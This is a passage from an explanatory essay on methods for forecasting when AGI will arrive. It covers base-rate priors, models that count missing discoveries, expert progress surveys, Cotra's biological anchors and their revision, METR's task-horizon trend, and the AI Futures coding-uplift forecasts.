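| Laplace's rule, calendar years | 1.4% | 12% |
| First-year chance of 1/100 | 59% | 5.6% |
| First-year chance of 1/300 | 81% | 2.6% |

The record therefore favours the twenty-year median over the ten-year one by about eleven to one. Given the same record, someone who in 1956 was equally confident in Laplace's rule and in a first-year chance of 1/300 should now give Laplace's rule less than 2% of their confidence.

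The same test applies if we count researcher-years. If total effort has doubled every ten years since 1956, it is now 128 times what it was then. The chance that all this effort would fail was 1/128, again 0.8%.

But the test only applies to people who think the chance was this high all along. Karpathy's ten-year forecast, for example, was about the decade from 2025 and implies nothing about the 1960s. Early researchers may have had almost no chance because their computers were too weak. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer about as powerful as a human brain. If the median wait had stayed at ten years since then, there would have been a 16% chance of reaching 2026 without AGI, so its absence is hardly surprising. Laplace's rule with the same starting date gives a 27% chance of AGI in the next ten years and a median wait of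 27 years.

Starting the count late makes short forecasts much easier to defend, so the start date needs an independent justification. A critic could instead choose an early date, because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally lowers Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. He thinks this gives too much weight to centuries in which technology barely changed. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 together count as only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the estimate for 2036 is about 3%, compared with 4.2% if the count starts in 1956.

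### Which projects resemble AGI

Every project belongs to many reference classes, which suggest different rates. Powered flight took 104 years if we count from 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, to the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, but only four if we count from the brothers' first experiments in 1899. Judging by mathematical conjectures, the median wait is about 170 years. Physicists have worked on fusion power since around 1950 and still can't supply electricity from it commercially, so fusion shows only that some projects take more than 75 years.

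Leaving out unfinished projects like fusion makes success look faster than it is. Including every ambitious goal creates the opposite problem. Another commenter under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observes that the same starting chance should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. A critic can reasonably say that the forecaster's choice of reference class determines the forecast.

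The best reply is to calculate how much the choice of comparison matters after seventy years of failure. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster had taken each of these waits as the median for AGI. The chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 would be 12% using the Wright brothers' four years, 5.4% using the 104 years counted from Cayley, and 4% using the conjectures. It would be 4.3% using fusion, if fusion ends up taking 150 years.

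Reference classes that suggest fast progress make little difference because seventy years of failure outweigh the early optimism. If we count calendar years from 1956 and use Davidson's formula, no reference class can raise the chance of AGI within ten years above 12.5%, though slower ones can put it well below that. The choice of reference class therefore can't produce a ten-year median by itself. To get a higher chance, a forecaster must have been very confident of a fast rate at the outset, start the count later or define a trial differently.

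Fusion also shows why the definition of a trial matters more. Suppose a project has had the same budget every year for 75 years. Its total effort will take another 75 years to double, so counting effort gives a median wait of 75 years. If total effort on AI doubles every ten years, the same reasoning gives a median of ten. People who compare AGI to fusion because both always seem a few years away are assuming that time spent matters more than work done. They may be right, but they need other evidence to show it.

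A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong visual guide to Davidson's report, objects to the whole method, arguing that there was no clear "first trial" and that its chance of success needn't tell us anything about later ones. For instance, AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, but Davidson's main model makes 1957 more likely.

He accepts that the model is unrealistic here, and he also tested one in which AGI requires several steps in order. If both models give the same chance of success over the first hundred years, their annual chances differ by less than a factor of about two after about fifty years. The results are close because neither model assumes anything about how many steps remain, so even in the step-by-step model there could be just one left.

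Davidson left out evidence about the remaining steps because he intended his figure as a starting point, to be adjusted using other evidence. He says the method is of little use when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are going. To raise the chance of AGI within ten years from his 2.6% to 50%, the other evidence has to be about 37 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Starting from Laplace's 12%, it has to be about seven times as likely. The hypothetical expert who was twice as likely to say "within ten years" when AGI was near supplies a factor of two. Five such experts with independent evidence would supply a factor of 32, which is enough to reach 50% from Laplace's figure but not quite from Davidson's.

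## Dates drawn from a list of missing discoveries

Davidson's starting point leaves out any evidence about how many steps remain, but many researchers think they know roughly what those steps are. They name abilities that current AI systems lack and argue that AGI will require discovering how to supply them. If they are right, a forecaster could count the missing discoveries, estimate how often the field makes one, and calculate a date. But researchers disagree about whether AGI requires any new discoveries.

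### The dispute over scaling

Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. One side expects existing methods to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and incremental improvements. Its best evidence is the scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and how well the resulting model predicts text. These have held while training runs grew by several orders of magnitude and the models became competent at coding, mathematics and medicine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is on this side, and predicted in January 2026 that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

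LeCun, who designed the 1989 network that Karpathy rebuilt, is probably the best-known critic. He argues that models trained to predict the next word can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack planning, sensory experience and a world model (an internal picture of how the world works). In 2022 he proposed a design that learns abstract descriptions of the world by observing it instead of by predicting words. Marcus is more sceptical and doubts how far any form of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, can go.

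Critics of current methods don't always expect a long wait. In October 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. His central guess was therefore no later than Karpathy's.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, thinks scaling worked for a while. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

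A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggests that most researchers agree with the critics. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The Decoder reports that 60% expected human-like thinking to need methods that are at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This is a much stronger claim, and close to what Marcus has long argued.

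It is easy to read too much into the 76%. It combines people who think AGI needs one good idea with people who think the field has to start again. Hassabis, who expects AGI within three years, might well have been in the 76%, because he leans towards thinking that AGI needs one or two breakthroughs. The sample was also 67% academic and only 19% corporate, as van der Weij notes, so it had few people from the companies that do most of the scaling. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before the improvement in coding agents that changed how Karpathy works.

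In the later Cybernews poll, a smaller majority (52.4%) said a fundamental discovery is needed. This isn't evidence that opinion has shifted, because the two polls had different respondents and different questions. Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect ordinary engineering to supply what is missing.

More test results may not settle the dispute, since both sides expect scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, work out causes, and reason reliably through many steps. But they point out that nobody has a good way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated pattern-matching.

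### Which gaps have narrowed

The Decoder's account of the AAAI survey names three abilities that systems lacked in 2025: long-term planning, continual learning and an understanding of the real world. All three appear on Hassabis's lists from 2026, but some of the gaps have clearly narrowed.

The clearest progress has been on unfamiliar puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorised answers would not help. In early 2025 leading models scored below 5% on the second version. By 20 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%, according to Sarma and colleagues. They say it is unclear how much of this is better abstract reasoning and how much is skill at this kind of puzzle. Planning has also improved, at least in software, where agents now complete much longer jobs.

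Memory is harder to judge because there are two ways to supply it. Karpathy explained to Patel that a model retains only a vague impression of its training text, while the text in its current conversation is directly available, like working memory. Patel calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) of its training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in the conversation, some 35 million times as much.

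An agent can keep written notes and reread them before each job, so that it seems to remember its employer's preferences even though the underlying model has learned nothing. Continual learning in the stricter sense would change the model itself, so that it improves with practice, as a new employee does. Hassabis still had both memory and continual learning on his list of missing discoveries in April 2026, which suggests he doesn't think notes are enough.

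If notes turn out to be good enough memory for AGI, then memory needed only engineering, not a discovery, and the list is too long. The list could also be too short. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

### From a list to a date

Suppose that AGI needs *k* more discoveries, that they come one after another, and that the field makes them at a steady average rate of *r* per year. The mean wait is then *k*/*r*. If the discoveries also come at random, like the constant hazard in earlier examples, the chance of having all of them within *t* years can be calculated. For two discoveries it is

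1 − (1 + *rt*) × e^(−*rt*).

Karpathy said in his interview that he had lived through "two or three" seismic shifts in about 15 years, or roughly one every six years, which gives a possible value of *r* = 1/6. At that rate, the median wait for two more discoveries is ten years.

| Discoveries still missing | Mean wait | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 4 years | 0.6 to 14 years |
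| 2 | 12 years | 10 years | 3 to 23 years |
| 3 | 18 years | 16 years | 7 to 32 years |
| 5 | 30 years | 28 years | 15 to 48 years |

This calculation is a reconstruction. Karpathy mentioned the shifts soon after giving his date, but he never said how many more were needed for AGI or calculated a date from them. The match with his ten-year forecast may be a coincidence, since assuming three missing discoveries would have given 16 years.

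Still, the model's mechanism is explicit, so a critic can test each input. The number of missing discoveries matters most. Raising it from one to five moves the median from 4 years to 28, and nobody knows which number is right. A forecaster who gives equal odds to every number from one to five gets a median of about 15 years and an 80% range of 3 to 36. Someone who sides with Amodei would set *k* to zero, in which case the model cannot be used to estimate the date.

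The rate is nearly as uncertain, because it is estimated from only two or three events. Suppose the forecaster starts with no idea of the rate and gives each order of magnitude the same weight. If there were two shifts in 15 years, the median wait for two more is 15 years, with an 80% range of about 4 to 62 years. If Karpathy remembers three shifts instead of two, the median falls to about 9 years and the range to about 2.5 to 32.

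Some of his shifts probably should not count, either. The three he described to Patel were the move to neural networks after 2012, the move to training systems on Atari games from around 2013, and the rise of large language models. He called the Atari work "a misstep" because researchers were trying to build complete agents before they had models good enough to support them. A shift can transform the field without supplying anything that AGI needs. If only half of all shifts supply a missing ingredient, the median wait for two ingredients doubles to 20 years.

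Karpathy said that shifts come with "almost surprising regularity", but the first two on his list were about a year apart. Sutskever's division of recent history suggests that the rate changes with what researchers are trying to do. If all two or three shifts fall within the age of research from 2012 to 2020, the rate during such an age is about one every three years. At that rate, the median wait for two more would be only about five years from the start of the next age of research.

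If two independent discoveries each take six years on average, the median time to make both falls from ten years to about seven when different teams can work on them at the same time instead of one after the other. But Karpathy's rate describes the whole field, which was already working on many ideas in parallel, so applying this reduction to his rate would count the benefit of parallel work twice.

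AI systems could also speed up the research. If they doubled its pace from the fifth year onward, the median would fall to about seven and a half years. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which this can't happen, because current systems can't make the creative leaps needed to invent their own successors. Sutskever has milder doubts. When Patel asked what the field would gain from a million copies of him, he said he expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another.

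### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, extrapolates from past progress instead of counting missing discoveries. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he describes asking specialists how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. If the answer is 5% and the pace stays the same, getting there takes 400 years in total (20/0.05), with 380 still to go. If the answer is 10%, it takes 200 years, with 180 to go.

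Asking specialists about progress in their own subfield has an advantage over asking them for a date, because they have watched that subfield for decades. Hanson estimated progress in work on probability at 5–10%. Over the next five years, he added answers from people he met at conferences. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, AGI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

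In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine learning researchers the same kind of question about the time they had spent in their area, and got a very different result. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the two sets of answers, assuming that progress is steady and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Who answered | Median wait, counted from 2020 |
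|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample, about 15 people | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their area (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 years |

So experience explains part of the difference. One possible reason is that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. Another is that progress did speed up, in which case a veteran's average includes many slow years that a newcomer's doesn't. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their area was accelerating. But in Hanson's sample, four people reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown.

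How he collected the answers may matter too. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* points out that he asked people in conversation and that their answers agree with his own views. But it also suggests that people asked directly when a project will finish tend to be too optimistic, which would favour his method.

The assumption of a steady pace is a bigger problem. Computing power also grew during the twenty years of progress. Suppose the amount available to researchers grew a thousandfold. Another 372 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, which is physically absurd. Either the growth stops, in which case the past pace of progress is no guide, or AGI needs vastly more computing power than anyone thinks plausible.

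A more reasonable reading is that specialists' percentages don't rise in a straight line. Someone whose savings double every year has only about 6% of a million dollars four years before reaching it. A critic can reply that computing power isn't what holds AI back, in which case the forecaster needs another reason to expect the old pace to continue.

Some of the answers are now old enough to check. Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% for language implied another eighty years. Language models' scores on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from roughly 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts score, according to Sarma and colleagues. The exam measures only part of what people do with language, and some of its questions may have been in the models' training data, but this rise is very hard to reconcile with eighty more years at the old pace. Pessimism about robots has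 held up better, since Hassabis still called robotics "way off" in January 2026.

The same method could give a long or a short wait for AGI, depending on which subfields AGI needs. Boi Faltings told Hanson that Faltings's own subfield, solving constraint problems such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier. The forecast date is much later if AGI needs the slowest subfield to reach human level, rather than the median one.

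Hanson has another argument that doesn't depend on the percentages. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that if progress isn't particularly lumpy and we don't know how close we are to AGI, we have good reason to think it's more than five years away. The last five years would be a small part of the whole path to AGI, so without knowing where we are on it, we should assume we're probably at an earlier point.

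In the discovery model, the width of the forecast range depends on whether progress comes from a few big discoveries or many small ones. If AGI needs two big discoveries that together take 12 years on average, the 80% range is 3 to 23 years. If it needs fifty small advances with the same total average, the range narrows to about 10 to 14 years, and a much earlier arrival is very unlikely. The seismic shifts Karpathy describes suggest that AI progress has come fairly often in large steps, while the scaling laws look smooth, so the history doesn't clearly support either version.

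### Whether anyone can date a discovery in advance

A more radical objection applies to every forecast of this kind. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second step is the most important, and it holds because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it.

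The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age person who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes its rim, spokes and hub, and by doing so invents it.

Popper's argument does rule out one way of predicting when AGI will arrive, which is to list the remaining jobs and add up how long they will take. An engineer can schedule a bridge this way, but it doesn't work for a method that nobody has thought of, because the list of jobs would be part of the method.

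But people can forecast when a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be. The editor of a mathematics journal can safely predict that it will publish dozens of new theorems next year without being able to state any of them. The editor knows how often theorems have arrived and expects the conditions that produced them to continue. Popper himself accepted that people can predict certain developments under certain conditions.

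Karpathy has only two or three past shifts from which to estimate a rate for AGI, while the editor has thousands of theorems. The rate may also depend on discoveries that nobody can foresee, such as a way for AI to do most of the research. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a narrow forecast such as "2030, plus or minus a year" if it depends on unknown ideas. But the argument doesn't show that a wide range is meaningless, or that the wait must be long.

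### Flight and the chain reaction

People close to a discovery can badly misjudge how long it will take. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur had made the prediction after a disappointing season with their gliders, and he may not have meant the number as a serious estimate. In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, published with Orville's approval, Wilbur says a thousand years.

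The other case is a closer parallel because it involved a specific missing discovery. Richard Rhodes tells the story in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to get that power. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more.

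Szilard had one item on his list, an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years failing to find it. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that he no longer saw a need to maintain it. A few days earlier, two chemists in Berlin who weren't looking for a chain reaction had found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard's list was short and correct, but he couldn't tell from it when the discovery would come.

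Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. In December 1942 he ran the first one. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the outcome alone doesn't make his estimate the mistake people often say it was. He was also estimating whether a chain reaction would work at all, not when.

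People remember these stories because the outcomes were surprising. Suppose experts see no way forward on a hundred projects and five of them succeed within five years. Someone collecting anecdotes will tell the stories of those five and have no reason to mention the other ninety-five. Optimists have also been wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

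These cases refute the claim that AGI must be decades away because nobody can see how to build it, but they don't show how often such surprises happen. To estimate that frequency, a forecaster needs a list that includes the failures, and base rates for long-sought technologies suggest waits of many decades.

### Five to twenty years

Sutskever gave no reasons for his range. When Patel asked for a forecast, Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20", and the conversation moved on. Earlier in the interview he had declined to explain how machines might learn as people do, because he couldn't discuss those ideas freely. He described his company's approach as some promising ideas that might or might not be correct. A listener can't tell why he chose 5 to 20 years rather than 2 to 10 or 20 to 80.

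There is good reason to give a range that wide, because nobody knows enough to justify a narrow forecast if the missing idea is unknown. For one, two or three discoveries, the discovery model gives ranges that are proportionally at least as wide. For four discoveries, at an average of one every three years, it gives an 80% range of 5 to 20 years and a median of 11, which is almost exactly his answer. He didn't say that he had anything like this in mind, but a sensible calculation could produce numbers like his.

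If he means that AGI will probably arrive within this range, his forecast implies that Amodei's one to two years is too early and that the surveys' dates for full automation are far too late. He may also have private evidence, since he said that his company had made "quite good progress" over the past year. It is hard to know how much weight to give that statement, because the company raised money at a valuation of $32 billion and has an obvious interest in the problem being solvable.

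His reasons support the lower end of his range much better than the upper end. He expects the current approach to stall before it produces a system that learns like a person, and he expects new ideas to take time to find and develop, which makes a date in the next two or three years unlikely. Nothing he told Patel explains why the search should be over within 20 years. Someone who shares his view of what is missing could just as reasonably give 5 to 40 years, and the middle of that range would not be close to ten.

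## Dates drawn from trends in computing and task length

If AI improves because researchers keep increasing something they can measure, a forecaster who thinks AGI needs no new discoveries can estimate when there will be enough of it. The measurable quantity serves as a proxy for progress towards AGI.

The forecaster chooses a proxy, measures its present level *L₀* and the factor *g* by which it grows each year, and decides what level *L* would amount to AGI. The wait in years is then

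*t* = log(*L* / *L₀*) / log *g*.

Researchers can usually measure *L₀* and *g*, but forecasters have to rely on judgment for *L* because there is no agreed example of AGI to measure.

The formula also shows that an error in the target *L* matters less when the proxy grows quickly. Setting *L* ten times too high makes the date one year late if the proxy grows tenfold a year, but 3.3 years late if it only doubles each year. An error in the growth rate is usually worse because it stretches or shrinks the whole wait.

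### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's. Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this more precisely as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

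Her proxy was the computing power used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). To estimate how much a transformative model would need, she looked at the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. But it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, since it could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the six answers she considered, which she called biological anchors, and the weight she gave each.

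| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
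| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors most of the weight in her forecast. They start from a network that does about as many operations per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it needs. The estimate depends on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This may be only a second for a network predicting the next word, but could be months for one learning to run a long research project. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

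She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Before any of these limits apply, the three rates together multiply the effective computing available to the largest training run by about 2.5 each year.

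The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052. According to Epoch AI, Cotra reported the round number 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The calculation is publicly available.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040. The research group Convergence Analysis lists her other new probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought the first transformative system would only need to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could speed up the rest. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

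The first change was to *L* and the second to *L₀*. She hadn't yet replaced the input that later proved furthest from the measurements.

### Whether the brain can fix a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks that comparisons with the brain can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with a forecast that Moravec published in 1988. Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10 trillion operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his projection, but human-level AI didn't follow because matching the brain's speed wasn't enough.

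Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. As knowledge grows, the computing power AGI requires must fall, and AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets that requirement. But nobody knows how to graph the requirement. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

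He compares this to predicting AGI from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra. Her main anchors use measured relationships between computing, data and performance in neural networks, and take only the size of the network from the brain. But the objection still applies to that size, because we can't tell from the brain whether a network a hundredth as large could do the job, or whether no network of this kind can do it at any size.

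Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report sets a soft upper limit on the date and doesn't try to pinpoint it. He argued that if training an enormous brain-sized network would work, however wastefully, somebody will have built transformative AI by the time a company can afford that training, either this way or by a cheaper method nobody has thought of yet. An unforeseen method can only bring the date forward. Cotra had made much the same argument in the report, but she still treated her date as a central estimate because obstacles she had left out, such as regulation, would push it later.

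Yudkowsky answered that there is no limit if the wasteful method doesn't work. He suspected that scaled-up versions of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far beyond it. That now looks too pessimistic, since the scaling laws have mostly held, but this doesn't show that scaling will lead to AGI.

Even if Karnofsky is right, an upper limit is much less informative than a date, because "probably no later than 2050" is compatible with both 2028 and 2048. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, but he knew several people who had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. They all had the same mechanism, so most of the difference must have come from how they used it and what else they believed.

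### The input that failed

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to ask why its date now looked so late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor model that Davidson, who also wrote the base-rate report, published in 2023. That model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

Crox compared the inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. Companies used about 3.6 times as much computing each year because they spent more, chips got cheaper and training runs got longer. Better algorithms also made each unit of computing about three times as useful each year.

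In a simplified version of the model, the date depends heavily on the growth rate. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The forecasters had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured about 200%. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for the date.

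Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had spent least time on. Her main source was a study of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers could do it with a forty-fourth of the computing, which meant the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because people can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. The argument was sensible, but later research contradicted it, finding that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet used up the easy improvements.

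Others had noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence supported the algorithm forecast, and a reader of Cotra's *Two-year update* asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years when newer data suggested it took one year.

But the measurements show only that the growth rate was wrong. They don't test *L*, which was set by judgment, so AGI could still take until 2050 if it needs far more computing than Cotra thought, or something other than computing. Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this is weak confirmation because models like Cotra's helped to form current opinion.

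### METR's task horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to an AI system's output than training compute, which is an input. Its task horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. The model nearly always succeeds at the shortest tasks and fails more often as they get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person an hour, though the model may finish it in minutes.

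METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between these two rates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

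In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, so METR has to guess at the curve there.

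To get a date from the horizon, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon would count as AGI. Suppose it is a working year, or 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 multiplies the horizon by 125, or almost exactly seven doublings. The table also gives the wait for other lengths.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
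| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 6.6 years |

The waits start from the spring of 2026, when the 16-hour figure was current. METR's warning makes that starting point uncertain, but even if the true horizon was 64 hours, every date in the four-month column would come forward by only eight months. The warning is more serious for the growth rate, because if METR can't measure horizons above 16 hours, its chart can't show whether the doubling has since sped up or slowed down.

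Each column also assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. Any number of doublings takes less than 40 months (4 / 0.1), so the horizon grows without limit in a little over three years, and the task length the forecaster chose hardly affects the date. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, seven take 38 months. A few years of measurements can't easily distinguish these cases.

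### The AI Futures forecasts

Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, has built a forecasting model around METR's measurements. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AGI comes later, and the group defines it as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

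In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, which helped bring their date forward. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which by itself brings the milestone more than six months closer if the doubling time is a constant four months. No automated coder yet existed to measure, so this part of the revision came from a different judgement about the target. A reader who saw only the new date might have attributed the whole change to faster progress.

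The meaning of a year on METR's scale is also somewhat uncertain. Alexander reports that the group has guessed AI needs a horizon of only weeks to months to start seriously improving itself, but that this horizon could be a very different number on METR's chart.

The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people who disagree about the shape of the trend can get very different dates. The group therefore added two more proxies, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the company's programmers. It gives coding uplift the most weight.

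The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

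| Inputs | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Uplift required is 32, not 20 | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | 13 months |
| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 months |

The alternative values all appear in the update. The 32 comes from the group's full model, and the 3.5 months and the uplift of 4 come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards.

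The group prefers uplift because its target level, *L*, is clearer than the one for task horizons. The table supports this, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. But the present level, *L₀*, is much less certain for uplift. METR could measure task horizons by giving models tasks, whereas estimates of today's uplift range from almost nothing to fourfold and rely partly on programmers' self-reports.

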